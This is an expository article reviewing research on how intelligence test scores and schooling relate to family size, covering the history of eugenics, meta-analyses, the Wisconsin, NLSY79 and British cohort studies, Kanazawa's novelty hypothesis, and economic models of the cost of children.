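# Cognitive ability, education and the number of children people have in modern populations

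## Measuring ability, schooling and family size

In many modern populations, people who score higher on intelligence tests or spend longer in education have fewer children than others of their generation. The differences are mostly small, a fraction of a child between one broad group and the next, and tend to be larger among women. Among Swedish and Norwegian men, however, the lowest scorers have the smallest families. Researchers have argued about the pattern for more than a century, at first because they feared its effect on the population and more recently because it is hard to reconcile with evolutionary theory.

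Daniel Vining, in *Social versus reproductive success* (1986), called the inverse relation between success and fertility the central theoretical problem of human sociobiology, the field that explains social behaviour by natural selection. Genetic variants become more common when their carriers have more surviving children. Leaving more copies of one's genes can therefore be called the "selected objective", and one might expect people who plan and earn well to be good at it. In pre-industrial societies people of high status usually did have more children, as Kolk and Barclay (2019) note in *Cognitive ability and fertility among Swedish men born 1951–1967*. Both men and women still rate intelligence as attractive in a partner. The inverse relation is also odd for economists, since children cost a great deal and people with more money can afford more of them.

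One answer is that ability itself makes people less inclined to have children. On this view, people who reason better and look further ahead see more ways to spend their lives, control their fertility more reliably, and depart further from the behaviour that natural selection favoured. The other answer emphasises circumstances. Long schooling and demanding jobs fill the years in which people would otherwise start a family, and they raise the opportunity cost of a child, which is what a parent gives up to raise it, above all earnings and career progress. Economists distinguish two effects of pay. Higher wages make time spent on children more costly, which tends to lower fertility (the substitution effect), while higher earnings make children more affordable, which tends to raise it (the income effect). The balance can differ between men and women and between countries, so choosing between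 the two answers requires knowing how general the pattern is. Swedish men, for example, are an exception, which would be strange if intelligence itself turned people away from having children.

Neither answer requires that anyone ever wanted to spread their genes. An adaptation executor acts on drives that once increased reproduction, such as sexual desire or affection for infants, without aiming to reproduce. LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* quotes the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, who hold that organisms in general are best understood this way because natural selection cannot tailor behaviour to each situation an individual meets.

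### Test scores and years of schooling

Cognitive ability means what different intelligence tests measure in common. People who do well on one kind of test, such as vocabulary, tend to do well on others, such as arithmetic or puzzles with shapes. Psychologists summarise what the tests share as a single score, usually on the IQ scale, which has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation (the typical distance from the mean) of 15. About two thirds of people score between 85 and 115.

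The tests used in the fertility studies vary a good deal. Van Court and Bean (1985), in *Intelligence and Fertility in the United States*, used ten vocabulary questions that the General Social Survey, a recurring survey of American adults, put to 6,021 people. The test is crude but fairly consistent, with a reliability of 0.79, where 1 would mean no random error. The Swedish military tested nearly every young man at about 18 for logical, spatial, verbal and technical ability and scored him on a nine-step scale, with each step equal to 7.5 IQ points. Because the military renormed the scores every year, they measure a man's standing among men his own age, not whether ability rose or fell over time.

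Sear and Townsend (2023), in *'Dysgenic fertility' is an ideological, not a scientific, concept*, object that cognitive tests favour abilities that formal education develops, and that what they measure may not mean the same thing everywhere. This objection is strongest for comparisons between cultures. It is weaker when a researcher compares men who grew up in one country and went through the same schools, and weaker still when the men are brothers.

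Researchers measure schooling by years completed or highest qualification. In the American survey, schooling correlated at 0.5 with the vocabulary score, so many people had high scores and little schooling, or the reverse. Using schooling as a substitute for ability would obscure the disputed question of whether ability affects family size directly or through another factor such as schooling, which is called mediation. The substitution is tempting because governments record everyone's schooling but rarely test ability.

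Results from two places show how much this matters. Retherford and Sewell, in *How Intelligence Affects Fertility*, followed a large sample of pupils who finished high school in Wisconsin in 1957, and found that higher IQ went with slightly smaller families, more so for women. They then used path analysis, a method that splits an association into a direct part and the parts that run through intermediate steps. Education turned out to carry the whole of the negative link, according to the summary that Kolk and Barclay (2020) give in *Do income and marriage mediate the relationship between cognitive ability and fertility?* In Sweden, where the link for men is positive, education carried none of it: Kolk and Barclay found much the same gradient among men with only primary schooling, among those with secondary schooling and among graduates. (A gradient is how completed fertility rises or falls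 as ability or schooling rises.)

Comparing people at the same level of education is an imperfect way to isolate the effect of ability. Schooling both raises test scores and depends on them, and having a child at eighteen can cut schooling short. Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2023), in *Stability and change in male fertility patterns by cognitive ability*, also warn of collider bias. Someone with a high score who left school at sixteen probably differs from other high scorers in some way, perhaps through illness or trouble at home, and that difference may affect how many children he has. A comparison among early leavers then mixes the effect of ability with the effect of whatever made the high scorers leave. Bratsberg and Rogeberg conclude that a credible causal estimate needs something like a reform that changes schooling but not ability, or ability but not schooling.

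Geneticists have added another measure, the polygenic score. It partly predicts a trait by summing many genetic variants, each weighted by its association with that trait.

### Counting children

Completed fertility is the number of children a person has had by the end of the childbearing years. Childlessness is the share of people who reach that point with none. A group in which nearly everybody has two children can have the same mean as a group in which many have none and some have five. Norwegian men with low scores tend towards the second pattern. Because averages can hide such differences, demographers also look at parity progression, the probability that someone with a given number of children has another. It shows whether two groups begin to differ at the first child or at the fourth.

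Differences in age at first birth can reverse a result. In the Swedish registers, fathers in the lowest score group had their first child at 27.6 on average, and those in the highest at 31. When Kolk and Barclay counted children born before age 30, low scorers had well more than high scorers, and at the youngest ages they had twice as many as the highest scorers. By 45 the order had reversed. A researcher who stops counting at 35 will mistake families started late for small ones, and several well-known American results come from samples of people about that age or younger. Vining's national sample from the late 1970s covered ages 25 to 34. The youngest group that Van Court and Bean analysed averaged 0.2 children, so its negative correlation mostly reflects who starts early.

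### What a correlation amounts to

Most studies report their result as a correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that describes how closely two quantities move together. Pooled across published studies, the correlation between test scores and number of children is about −0.11. Multiplying this by the standard deviation of family size gives the difference in number of children associated with one standard deviation in test scores, or 15 IQ points. If the standard deviation of family size is 1.3 children, each additional 15 IQ points goes with about 0.14 fewer children per person, or 14 fewer per hundred people. For any single person, the score predicts almost nothing, because only a little over 1% of the variation in family size is associated with test scores (the square of the correlation, 0.012).

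Small differences can still add up over a population, and for this researchers use the selection differential, the difference between the average of a trait weighted by number of children and its plain average. Take an invented population of three equal groups, with mean IQs of 85, 100 and 115, who have 2.1, 1.9 and 1.7 children. The plain mean is 100. To get the child-weighted mean, count each group's score once for every child:

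(85 × 2.1 + 100 × 1.9 + 115 × 1.7) ÷ (2.1 + 1.9 + 1.7) = 564 ÷ 5.7 = 98.9

The selection differential is about −1 IQ point. Geneticists often calculate it from relative reproductive success, which is a person's number of children divided by the average for people born in the same year. In the example, this is 1.11 for the lowest group, 1.00 for the middle one and 0.89 for the highest, and weighting the scores by these numbers gives an average of 98.9 again. The differential also equals the correlation between score and number of children, multiplied by the two standard deviations and divided by the mean number of children. A correlation of −0.11, standard deviations of 15 IQ points and 1.3 children, and a mean of 1.9 children give −1.1 points, so the differential in the invented example is close to what the pooled studies suggest for real populations.

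The next generation's average would shift by the full point only if children fully inherited their parents' scores, which they do not. Kolk and Barclay's earlier working paper, *Cognitive ability and fertility amongst Swedish men*, gives a correlation of 0.3 to 0.4 between parents' and children's scores. It puts heritability (the share of the variation in a trait that goes with genetic differences) at 0.5 to 0.8 in twin studies. The standard formula for selection multiplies the differential by heritability, which would give a shift of 0.5 to 0.8 of a point per generation if nothing else changed. But schooling and nutrition also affect test scores, and such influences have seldom stayed constant. Bratsberg and Rogeberg, who calculated the differential for Norwegian men as a gain of about half a point, give the same caution about inheritance and note that their figure excludes women.

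### Eugenic origins and the missing childless

The question came out of eugenics, a word Francis Galton coined in 1883 for the programme of "improving" a population by controlling who reproduces. In Britain the birth rate was falling fastest among better-off families. *Demography and the rise, apparent fall, and resurgence of eugenics* (Sear, 2021) recounts that many educated people assumed these families owed their position to superior inherited qualities, which would become rarer as the poor had more children. The 1911 census included questions on fertility so that officials could compare social groups. In a talk partly reprinted in *The outstanding scientist, R.A. Fisher*, Fisher, one of the founders of modern statistics, complained that the birth rate of the "most valuable classes" was well below that of the general population. Leonard Darwin, a son of Charles and an early president of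 the Eugenics Society, disliked the promotion of birth control because he thought that using it well took forethought, so it would shrink only the families of the prudent. This was an early form of the argument that foresight itself lowers fertility.

The eugenics movement did great harm. Indiana passed the first compulsory sterilisation law in 1907. Most American states, parts of Canada and the Nordic countries passed similar laws and sterilised hundreds of thousands of people, mostly women. Nazi Germany went on to mass murder. Most social scientists abandoned eugenics in the decades after the war, but some of its vocabulary survived, above all "dysgenic fertility", a label for higher birth rates among people with supposedly undesirable traits. Sear and Townsend argue that the phrase presents a value judgement as a scientific hypothesis. They are right that it implies a judgement about whose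 children are welcome, and researchers can measure how family size varies with ability or schooling without using it.

The early researchers also made a mistake of method. They had few records of adults' scores and completed families, so they tested schoolchildren, asked how many siblings each had, and treated the answers as evidence about the parents. *Birth Rate and Native Intelligence* (1922) did this with 323 boys at Whittier State School, a California reformatory, assuming that a boy's IQ showed the relative intelligence of his "parental stock". Such studies nearly always found that children from large families scored lower. On this evidence, the psychologist Raymond Cattell predicted in the 1930s that average IQ would fall by 1.0 to 1.5 points per decade. But scores rose instead. Scotland tested all its 11-year-olds in 1932 and again in 1947, and the average rose by 2.3 points. Cattell's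 own repeat survey in England found a rise of 1.2.

Better schooling and nutrition could have hidden a genetic decline, as several people said at the time. But the sibling method was also flawed, because it can count a family with six children six times and a family with one child only once, and it misses adults without children. In 1962 Higgins, Reed and Reed studied the parents' generation instead, using a large Minnesota sample with known IQs and completed family sizes. According to Van Court and Bean's summary, test scores still correlated negatively with number of siblings, but very slightly positively with a person's own number of children. The difference depended on people who had never married, who made up 30% of those with IQs below 70, 10% of those between 100 and 110, and only 3–4% of those above 110.

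That study and the ones that followed it drew mainly on white Americans from a few northern states who had their children around the baby boom, so its finding did not settle the matter, although for about twenty years most specialists thought it had. In Van Court and Bean's national sample, the correlation between vocabulary score and number of children was negative in all fifteen birth cohorts, though close to zero in several. Childless people scored slightly higher than parents in nearly every cohort, so leaving them out would have made the negative correlation in this sample look weaker.

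The two findings may conflict less than they seem to. Household surveys are most likely to miss people with very low scores, who were also the least likely to marry in Minnesota. Even in the Swedish registers, about 2% of the men attended their military examination but did not take the ability test, most of them probably because of a disability. These men had 1.0 child on average, compared with 1.8 for the men who took the test.

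## The view that higher ability itself leads to fewer children

For most of human history, sex eventually led to children, whatever a couple had planned. Reliable contraception made parenthood a decision. People who think that cognitive ability itself lowers fertility argue that when parenthood is a choice, those who reason well and look ahead will have fewer children, while those who do so less well will more often become parents without having decided to. On this view, people with higher ability should have fewer children wherever people control their own fertility, and the difference should grow as control gets easier.

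Several findings support this view. Lower test scores in childhood predict larger families decades later, so parenthood cannot have caused the low scores. American researchers have found this negative correlation repeatedly, in different cohorts and with different tests, and it also appears in samples from China and the Caribbean.

This view also predicts that if two women left education at the same age with the same qualification, but one scores 15 IQ points higher, the higher scorer will have fewer children on average. Its main rival, the view that ability matters only because it keeps people in education longer, predicts that the two will have about the same number.

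### The pooled studies

The pooled correlation of −0.11 comes from Heeney's (2018) master's thesis, *A meta-analysis of the relationship between general cognitive ability and fertility*, which averages the results of earlier studies. Heeney began with 737 records and ended with 17 datasets that had both test scores and a count of each person's own children. Reeve, Heeney and Woodley of Menie published the work as a journal article in the same year. The correlation was −0.13 among women and −0.06 among men. Unpublished null results probably do not explain the pooled correlation, since Heeney calculated that it would take 36 more datasets with no correlation to bring the average closer to zero than −0.05.

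Heeney attributes about 95% of the variation in the datasets' results to real differences between the studies rather than to chance. The true correlation must therefore vary with the population or the method, and the average depends on which studies happen to exist. Of the 17 datasets, twelve are American, two are from Asia, one is from Dominica and two are from Europe. The European datasets are both British, and they entered the analysis only as a comparison of people who had children with people who had none. Their correlation was only −0.05 and could easily be zero. Heeney's search ended in January 2016, before the studies of Swedish conscripts appeared, so the average leaves out those men, among whom higher ability went with more children.

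The correlation also varies with age. Project TALENT, an American survey, supplied 86% of the people in the meta-analysis, and they were under 35 on average when researchers counted their children. Heeney's method of averaging prevents one very large survey from dominating the result. Across all the datasets, the correlation was −0.16 in samples with an average age below 35 and −0.11 in those with an average of 50 or more. When Heeney used 45 as the cutoff instead, the correlation for the older men was −0.03, too small to distinguish from zero.

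The gap between the sexes was widest among Black participants, at −0.25 for women and −0.01 for men, though each figure comes from only two or three datasets. If higher ability by itself led people to have fewer children, it is hard to see why it would do so for Black women but barely for Black men.

One comparison in the meta-analysis does support the ability view. Among Americans who turned 30 after *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 ruling that legalised abortion nationwide, the correlation was −0.14, against −0.08 for those who turned 30 earlier. Heeney suggests that the link strengthens when people have full control over reproduction. But Meisenberg (2010), in *The reproduction of intelligence*, points to the growth of higher education in those years, especially among women. Between 1960 and 1980, the number of degrees American colleges awarded each year rose from 477,000 to 1.7 million, and women's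 share rose from 34% to 49%. Meisenberg notes that among Americans born before 1930, the correlation had been about equally negative for both sexes. The timing fits wider access to higher education at least as well as wider access to abortion.

Some authors in this literature have ties to eugenic advocacy or to hereditarianism, the position that genes explain most differences in intelligence, often including differences between racial groups. Richard Lynn, whose work Heeney cites throughout, argued for eugenics in print. Lynn and Meisenberg both edited *Mankind Quarterly*, a journal long associated with claims of racial hierarchy, and two of the 17 datasets come from papers published there. These ties are a reason to read such authors' interpretations and choice of analyses with care, but a weaker reason to doubt the data, because the larger datasets mostly come from surveys that governments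 and universities set up for other purposes. For example, Meisenberg did not choose the test or count the children in the American survey described below, and anyone can download the data and repeat the analysis. The design of each study is a better guide to how far its result can be trusted than its author's ties are.

### Three cohorts

The best evidence for the view that higher ability itself leads to fewer children comes from three long-running surveys that measured people's cognitive ability when they were young and later recorded how many children they had.

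The oldest sample is the Wisconsin one that Retherford and Sewell used. It began with 10,317 randomly chosen pupils in their last year of high school in 1957, nearly all of them white, who had taken a standard IQ test the year before. By 1975 they were about 36, and 4,316 men and 4,782 women gave full histories of their marriages and births. Retherford and Sewell counted births before the 35th birthday, which they estimated to be 93% of lifetime births. Women with an IQ of 85 had 2.85 children on average, and women with an IQ of 115 had 2.53. For men the figures were 2.41 and 2.23. IQ accounted for less than 1% of the variation in family size in either sex.

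Part of the difference arose because higher scorers in this cohort more often stopped at two children. For married women with two children, the probability of having a third by age 35 was 72% at an IQ of 85 and 65% at 115. For men, it fell from 62% to 56%. Among women, the probability of going on from a third child to a fourth showed a similar drop. People who were still unmarried at 35 had above-average scores. This is the reverse of the earlier Minnesota finding, perhaps because a sample of high-school graduates leaves out most people with very low scores.

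The National Longitudinal Survey of Youth 1979 (NLSY79) covers Americans born about twenty years later. They took the armed forces' aptitude tests in 1980, at ages 15 to 23, and reported how many children they had in 2004, at ages 39 to 47, when few would have more. Controlling for age, Meisenberg found correlations between test scores and number of children of −0.16 for white women, −0.07 for white men, −0.24 for Black women and −0.03 for Black men, though the last was too small to distinguish from zero. Assuming a heritability of 0.5, Meisenberg estimated that selection would lower average IQ by about 0.8 points per generation if nothing else changed. Retherford and Sewell had estimated about a third of a point for Wisconsin. During the twentieth century, better schooling and other improvements had raised scores by roughly ten points per generation.

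Among white women in the NLSY79, family size had a correlation of −0.18 with word knowledge but only −0.08 with speed at coding symbols. In general, the more closely a subtest correlated with the others, the better it predicted family size. This seems to support the ability view, because it suggests that general ability matters more than any particular skill. Meisenberg offers another explanation. Psychologists designed intelligence tests to predict success at school, so the most typical subtests will also be the best predictors of anything that schooling causes.

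The British evidence comes from the National Child Development Study, which set out to follow all of the more than 17,000 babies born in Great Britain in one week of March 1958. They took eleven tests at the ages of 7, 11 and 16, and at 47 they reported whether they had ever had a child. *Intelligence and childlessness* (Kanazawa, 2014) combined the eleven tests into one score. Childless women averaged 105.3 and mothers 101.7. Fathers scored slightly higher than childless men, but the difference was not reliable.

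Kanazawa reports that each additional 15 IQ points lowered a woman's odds of becoming a mother by 21–25%, depending on what else the analysis held constant. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not, and here the probability changes less than the odds do. About 83% of the women in the study became mothers, which gives odds of nearly 5 to 1. Lowering those odds by a quarter gives 3.7 to 1, which means about 79% would become mothers and the childless share would rise from 17% to 21%.

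People also dropped out of the study over the years, and both high scorers and parents were more likely to stay. If either a high score or having children makes people more likely to stay, the low scorers who remain will include more than their share of parents, which can create a negative correlation between scores and having children where none exists. It therefore does not follow that the dropout works against the hypothesis and makes the test strict, as Kanazawa argues. The distortion is probably small, since 83% of those who were parents at 42 took part in every round, compared with 79% of those who were childless.

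### Novel preferences

Kanazawa's explanation for this effect differs from the argument about foresight. He proposes that the human brain adapted to life on the African savanna and has trouble with things that did not exist there. General intelligence, on this account, evolved to handle whatever was new, because people had no instinct for it. Kanazawa combines the two ideas in the "Savanna-IQ Interaction Hypothesis", under which abler people should understand new ideas and ways of living more easily, and so should be more likely to adopt them. Ability should make no difference to preferences that our ancestors already had.

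Kanazawa has applied this to many habits. Staying up late was rare before artificial light, strong alcoholic drinks and most drugs are less than 10,000 years old, and atheism may be recent too, so on his theory more able people should be more inclined to all of them. Deliberate childlessness is the extreme case, because all our ancestors had at least one child. The new preference need not be sensible, and Kanazawa calls voluntary childlessness "highly maladaptive" in the biological sense. Schooling plays no part in the theory. If more able people have fewer children because they are more receptive to new ways of living, holding schooling constant should not change the effect of ability.

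The results for British men are a serious problem for the theory, which makes the same prediction for both sexes. As predicted, higher-scoring men were somewhat more likely at 23 to say that they wanted no children, but by 47 they were no more likely to be childless. Kanazawa considers whether women's preference for intelligent partners might have led more of these men to become fathers, but finds little evidence of this, since they had not married more often. Kanazawa also considers whether abler women have to choose between a career and a family while abler men do not, which would explain the sex difference without appealing to novelty. Kanazawa rejects this explanation because the result for women remains after controlling for education and earnings at 23, but that argument relies heavily on one early measure of a career.

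The theory is also vague about what counts as new. Kanazawa treats theft and assault as ancient, which fits the lower average scores of criminals, and illegal drug use as modern, which fits the higher scores of users. Sorting family life in the same way could yield almost any prediction. A planned family of two is as new as planned childlessness, so the theory could predict that abler people choose either. Universities are new as well, so it could equally predict that abler people take readily to long schooling, which then reduces their fertility.

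Yong and Kanazawa (2025), in *Able But Unwilling*, extend the theory to physical development. Some researchers think that intelligence is one sign of a body that generally works well. If so, more intelligent people should also mature well and be capable of having children early. Yong and Kanazawa predicted that they would reach puberty sooner but start families later, because people can't control when they reach puberty but can mostly control when they have children.

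They tested this on the British cohort and on Add Health, a survey of Americans who were in secondary school in the mid-1990s. In Britain, girls with IQs above 125 had their first period at an average age of 12.6 and their first child at 27.9. For girls with IQs below 75, the ages were 13.2 and 21.5. Boys showed the same pattern. In the American survey, the highest-scoring women had an average of 0.43 children by age 29, compared with 1.50 for the lowest-scoring. The link between ability and earlier puberty was weak but held in both countries after controls for schooling and nutrition.

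These results count against the explanation that high scorers have children late because they mature late. They are much less informative about why high scorers wait, since a woman might have her first child late because she wanted to finish a degree first or because she was drawn to an unusual way of life. Several of the behavioural differences also disappeared once Yong and Kanazawa controlled for schooling, nutrition and, in the American data, health. With these controls, ability no longer predicted American women's age at first sex or whether they were married at 22, and higher scorers had slightly more sexual partners before 18, the opposite of the prediction.

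The study counted children when participants were 33 in Britain and 29 in the United States, so it does not separate people who have fewer children from those who have them later. The age of counting mattered in Britain, where the correlation between ability and number of children weakened between ages 23 and 33, from −0.34 to −0.20 for women and from −0.21 to −0.09 for men.

### People with the same schooling

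Results from the Wisconsin and British cohorts point to opposite answers to the question about the two women with equal schooling. The table shows the difference in number of children associated with an additional 15 IQ points in each cohort, first among everyone and then among people with the same schooling.

| Group | Outcome | Everyone | Same schooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin women (Retherford and Sewell) | Children by 35 | −0.16 | +0.01 |
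| Wisconsin men (Retherford and Sewell) | Children by 35 | −0.09 | +0.02 |
| British women (Kanazawa) | Odds of parenthood | −25% | −24% |
| British men (Kanazawa) | Odds of parenthood | +6% | +6% |

The figures for British men, and the Wisconsin figures for people with the same schooling, are too small to distinguish from zero.

In Wisconsin, Retherford and Sewell found that each additional year of education went with 0.24 fewer children for women and 0.09 fewer for men. Their regressions imply that 15 more IQ points went with about 0.7 more years of education for women and 1.2 for men. Multiplying the two gives 0.17 fewer children for women and 0.10 fewer for men, so education accounts for slightly more than the whole negative link between ability and number of children. Education also explains why the link was stronger among women. Ability lengthened men's education more than women's,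 but each year of education went with a much larger drop in births among women. Once Retherford and Sewell held education constant, the sex difference in the effect of ability vanished.

Results from the NLSY79 mostly match those from Wisconsin. Meisenberg divided the effect of ability into a direct effect and an indirect effect through schooling, income, marriage, religious attendance and attitudes to women's roles. On the scale of a correlation, the direct effect for white women was −0.03 and the indirect effect was −0.13, mainly through education and income. For Black women, the effects were −0.06 and −0.20. Neither group's direct effect was distinguishable from zero. White men were the exception, with a direct effect of −0.07 and an indirect effect of only −0.02. A second version of the model, which estimated ability from all ten subtests, gave somewhat larger direct effects for white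 men and women, but Meisenberg advises caution with it because the abilities it is meant to separate overlap heavily.

Kanazawa found a direct effect of ability among British women but not men, while Meisenberg's main model shows one among white American men but not women. If able people generally tended to avoid having children, the effect should not switch from one sex to the other between surveys.

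Results from other samples are also mixed. Retherford and Sewell describe a survey of 1,827 married white American women, in which J. Richard Udry (1978) found slightly fewer children among the highest scorers even with education held constant, though many of the women were still young. They also describe two samples of American men in which Olneck and Wolfe (1980) found a small positive correlation between ability and number of children, which grew when education and income were held constant. Kanazawa cites an analysis of Project TALENT in which ability and education each predicted parenthood separately, education much more strongly. He also cites a study of Danish twin sisters in which ability made no difference to age at first birth once education was held constant. For women, this evidence mostly favors schooling over ability itself as the reason for having fewer children.

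Kanazawa's explanation for the conflict is that the British study measured ability better, with eleven tests where Wisconsin had one. The point is a good one as far as it goes. When a test is noisy, years of schooling act as a second measure of ability, and schooling gets the credit for some of what ability did. But the same logic works against the British result. Kanazawa measured education on a six-step scale of qualifications at age 23, which correlated at only 0.49 with the age at which people said they had left full-time education. A precise measure of ability alongside a rough measure of schooling will tend to favour ability. (Kanazawa also faults the Project TALENT analysis for putting IQ on a scale with a standard deviation of 10 instead of 15. That changes the units and cannot weaken a correlation.)

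In Kanazawa's analysis of British women, each additional standard deviation of schooling was associated with about 10% lower odds of motherhood among women of equal ability. The margin of error runs from roughly 21% lower to 4% higher. Kanazawa therefore did not show that schooling had no effect, and it could matter nearly as much as ability does in the same analysis.

The two studies also used different outcomes, with Kanazawa measuring whether people ever became parents and Retherford and Sewell measuring how many children they had. These results can differ because groups with the same average number of children can have different shares of childless people. Schooling might mainly discourage third births, for example, while ability affects whether people have any children. There is some evidence for this in the British cohort. When Yong and Kanazawa used the number of children by 33 as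 the outcome, education and ability both predicted fewer children among women. Among men, ability no longer made a reliable difference at that age once education was held constant. Education had mattered very little for parenthood by 47, although the difference in age must explain some of this contrast.

The Wisconsin sample left out the quarter of the age group who had not finished high school, who had lower scores and more children. When Retherford and Sewell included estimates for them in an earlier paper, the selection differential grew from −0.5 to −0.8 IQ points. They thought that education would account for the effect in the full cohort as well, but they could not check. Their data would not show a direct effect of ability that operates mainly among people who left school early. Their count of children also stopped at age 35, which probably missed more births among graduates than among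 others and so made education look more important than it was.

The British result for women is weaker than the abstract suggests. With every control included, the sample shrank from 2,654 women to 1,177, and the result was only just significant, at p = 0.038 (the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real link). When Kanazawa left out women who had no earnings at 23, p rose to 0.059, just above the usual threshold. When Kanazawa used average earnings from 23 to 47, the effect of ability was no longer significant. Kanazawa reasonably objects that childless women have more time to earn, so lifetime earnings are partly a result of childlessness. The analysis also did not hold marriage constant, because the variable used for it must be wrong. The paper's descriptive statistics show that the women had married an average of 0.011 times by age 47, which is not possible for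 people born in Britain in 1958.

Better data would solve some of these problems, but not the collider bias that Bratsberg and Rogeberg warn of. People with equal schooling but different scores also tend to differ in other ways, such as ambition or family money, and this can produce either result.

An invented example shows how. Suppose that schooling is simply ability plus ambition, that the two are unrelated, and that each unit of either lowers the number of children by 0.1. Schooling itself does nothing. Then, leaving aside a constant,

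children = −0.1 × ability − 0.1 × ambition = −0.1 × schooling.

A researcher with no measure of ambition will find that schooling fully explains the differences in how many children people have, and that ability adds nothing. This matches the Wisconsin result, but the conclusion is wrong in this case because ability was a cause and schooling was not.

Now suppose that schooling is ability plus family money. Each unit of schooling really does lower the number of children by 0.1, while each unit of money raises it by 0.1 because children become easier to afford. Then

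children = −0.1 × (ability + money) + 0.1 × money = −0.1 × ability.

In this example, the researcher, who has not measured money either, will find that ability explains everything and schooling nothing. This matches the British result for women, but the conclusion is again wrong in the example, because ability worked only through schooling. Kanazawa controlled for parents' education and social class, which would catch part of such an influence. Some version of the first example could equally be true of Wisconsin.

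Early births can also cut education short, which makes the short education look like the cause of the births in a regression. Retherford and Sewell reduced this problem by counting all births up to age 35 and by looking separately at third and later children, most of whom arrive after education has ended. Schooling also raises test scores, and nearly half of the NLSY79's members had already left school when they took the test. Assuming that each year of schooling adds two IQ points, Meisenberg calculated that scores from a test at age 28 would have correlated slightly more strongly with family size, and concluded that the effects of schooling and intelligence are hard to separate.

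The evidence that ability has an effect apart from schooling is therefore thin and rests mainly on a fragile result for women in one British cohort. But the Wisconsin and NLSY79 results do not prove that schooling is the cause. Settling that would take something like the reform Bratsberg and Rogeberg ask for.

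## The view that education and earnings make children more costly

The Wisconsin and NLSY79 results suggest that ability lowers fertility mainly through schooling. Economists usually attribute schooling's effect to the opportunity cost of a child, which rises with what the parent could earn. On this view, ability matters because employers pay for it, and an able woman may want children as much as anyone else.

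### From Becker to Willis

The economic theory began with a different explanation. Becker (1960), in *An Economic Analysis of Fertility*, treated children as durable goods, like cars or houses, which give satisfaction over many years. In his account, parents choose how many children to have and how much to spend on each. He called the amount spent on a child the child's "quality" and meant nothing more by the word. Families that grow richer mostly buy better cars rather than more of them. In the estimates Becker used, 10% more income raised spending on cars by about 20% but the number of cars by only 3%. He therefore expected richer couples to have slightly more children and to spend a good deal more on each.

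Most surveys found that richer couples had fewer children, which Becker attributed to unequal knowledge of contraception. In a 1941 survey of white Protestant couples in Indianapolis, the poorest group had 2.3 children on average and one of the better-off groups had 1.5. But among couples who had planned every birth, the richest had more than twice as many children as the poorest. This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of income, because it excludes couples who had a larger family as a result of an unplanned birth. In income groups where unplanned births are common, the couples who remain will mostly have small families. When Becker included every couple who had planned at least their last child, richer couples still had more children, but the difference was much smaller.

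Becker also looked at subscribers to Consumers Union, an American product-testing organisation, because he thought they would be unusually well informed. Among college graduates in this group, all from single-earner families, 10% more income went with about 1% more children.

The contraceptive explanation did not last because richer households went on having fewer children even after modern methods spread, as Goldin (2025) recounts in *The Downside of Fertility*. Becker had already suggested the idea that replaced it in a footnote, where he allowed that rich parents might put a higher value on time with their children. In 1963 Jacob Mincer found that fertility was lower where wives could earn more, and Willis (1974), in *Economic Theory of Fertility Behavior*, built a full model around the wife's time.

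Willis assumed that husbands always work full time and that only the wife's time is useful at home. If the wife has a job, a rise in her husband's pay makes children more affordable without making them more costly, so the couple should have more. A rise in her own pay also brings in money, but it means she gives up more pay for each hour she spends at home. Willis could not show which effect would be larger. He assumed that the higher cost would outweigh the extra income, so the theory's best-known prediction, that women with higher pay have fewer children, was one of its assumptions.

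If the wife has no paid job, even a rise in her husband's pay has an uncertain effect on how many children the couple has. They can buy more of everything except her time, so her time becomes scarcer relative to the other things needed to raise a child, and the implicit cost of another child rises. This helps explain why richer families had fewer children even when the mother did not work for pay, which was hard to explain with the simpler version of the theory.

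Becker and Lewis (1974), in *Interaction between Quantity and Quality of Children*, emphasised that the cost of another child also depends on how much parents spend on each one. Total spending is the number of children multiplied by the amount spent per child, so increasing either makes it more expensive to increase the other. A third child costs twice as much for a couple that plans to spend $20,000 a year on each child as for a couple that plans to spend $10,000. If spending per child rises fast enough with income, richer parents may have fewer children even though they could afford more.

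### How a higher wage pulls both ways

Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui (2022), in *Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans*, reduce the argument about time to two lines:

U = u(Y) + aN

Y = (1 − bN)W

W is the wage a person would earn by working all the time available, N is the number of children, and b is the share of working time that each child takes up. If b is 0.15, two children take up 30% of a parent's working time, so the remaining income, Y, is 70% of W. The function u(Y) gives the satisfaction a person gets from income, which rises more and more slowly as income grows. Each child adds a fixed amount of satisfaction, a, and U is the total satisfaction, which the person tries to maximize.

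Another child adds a to the total but lowers income by bW. Write u′(Y) for the satisfaction from one more unit of income. The net gain from another child is then

a − bW × u′(Y),

and people go on having children until it reaches zero. (N need not be a whole number, because it stands for the average among people in the same position.)

The wage enters this expression twice. It sets the price of a child, bW, and it also determines income, and so how much the person minds losing some of it. Differentiating the net gain with respect to W gives one term for each:

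−b × u′(Y) − bY × u″(Y).

The first term is the substitution effect, which is negative, and the second is the income effect. u″(Y) is the rate at which u′(Y) changes as income grows, and it is negative because each additional pound matters less than the one before. The two negatives make the income effect positive, which reflects the fact that better-paid people feel the loss of a given sum less.

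Which term is larger depends on how quickly additional income loses its value. Economists often describe this with a single number, σ, by writing

u(y) = (y^(1−σ) − 1) ÷ (1 − σ),

which becomes the natural logarithm of y when σ is exactly 1. Doubling someone's income cuts the value of a further pound to 57% of what it was if σ = 0.8, to a half if σ = 1 and to a quarter if σ = 2. With this function the two effects combine into −b × u′(Y) × (1 − σ). A higher wage therefore lowers fertility when σ is below 1 and raises it when σ is above 1.

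Suppose that b = 0.15 and that a has whatever value leads a person with a wage of 1 to have two children. Setting the net gain to zero and rearranging gives

1 − 0.15N = 0.7 × W^((1−σ)/σ).

The left side is the share of time spent earning. Now raise the wage by half.

| Wage | σ | Share of time spent earning | Income | Children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | any | 0.70 | 0.70 | 2.0 |
| 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.77 | 1.16 | 1.5 |
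| 1.5 | 1 | 0.70 | 1.05 | 2.0 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 0.57 | 0.86 | 2.9 |

The same pay rise reduces family size by half a child, leaves it unchanged or increases it by nearly one child, depending only on how much people value additional money. This flexibility lets the theory account for both populations where family size falls with income and populations where it rises. It also makes the theory hard to test, because some value of σ will reproduce a gradient in either direction.

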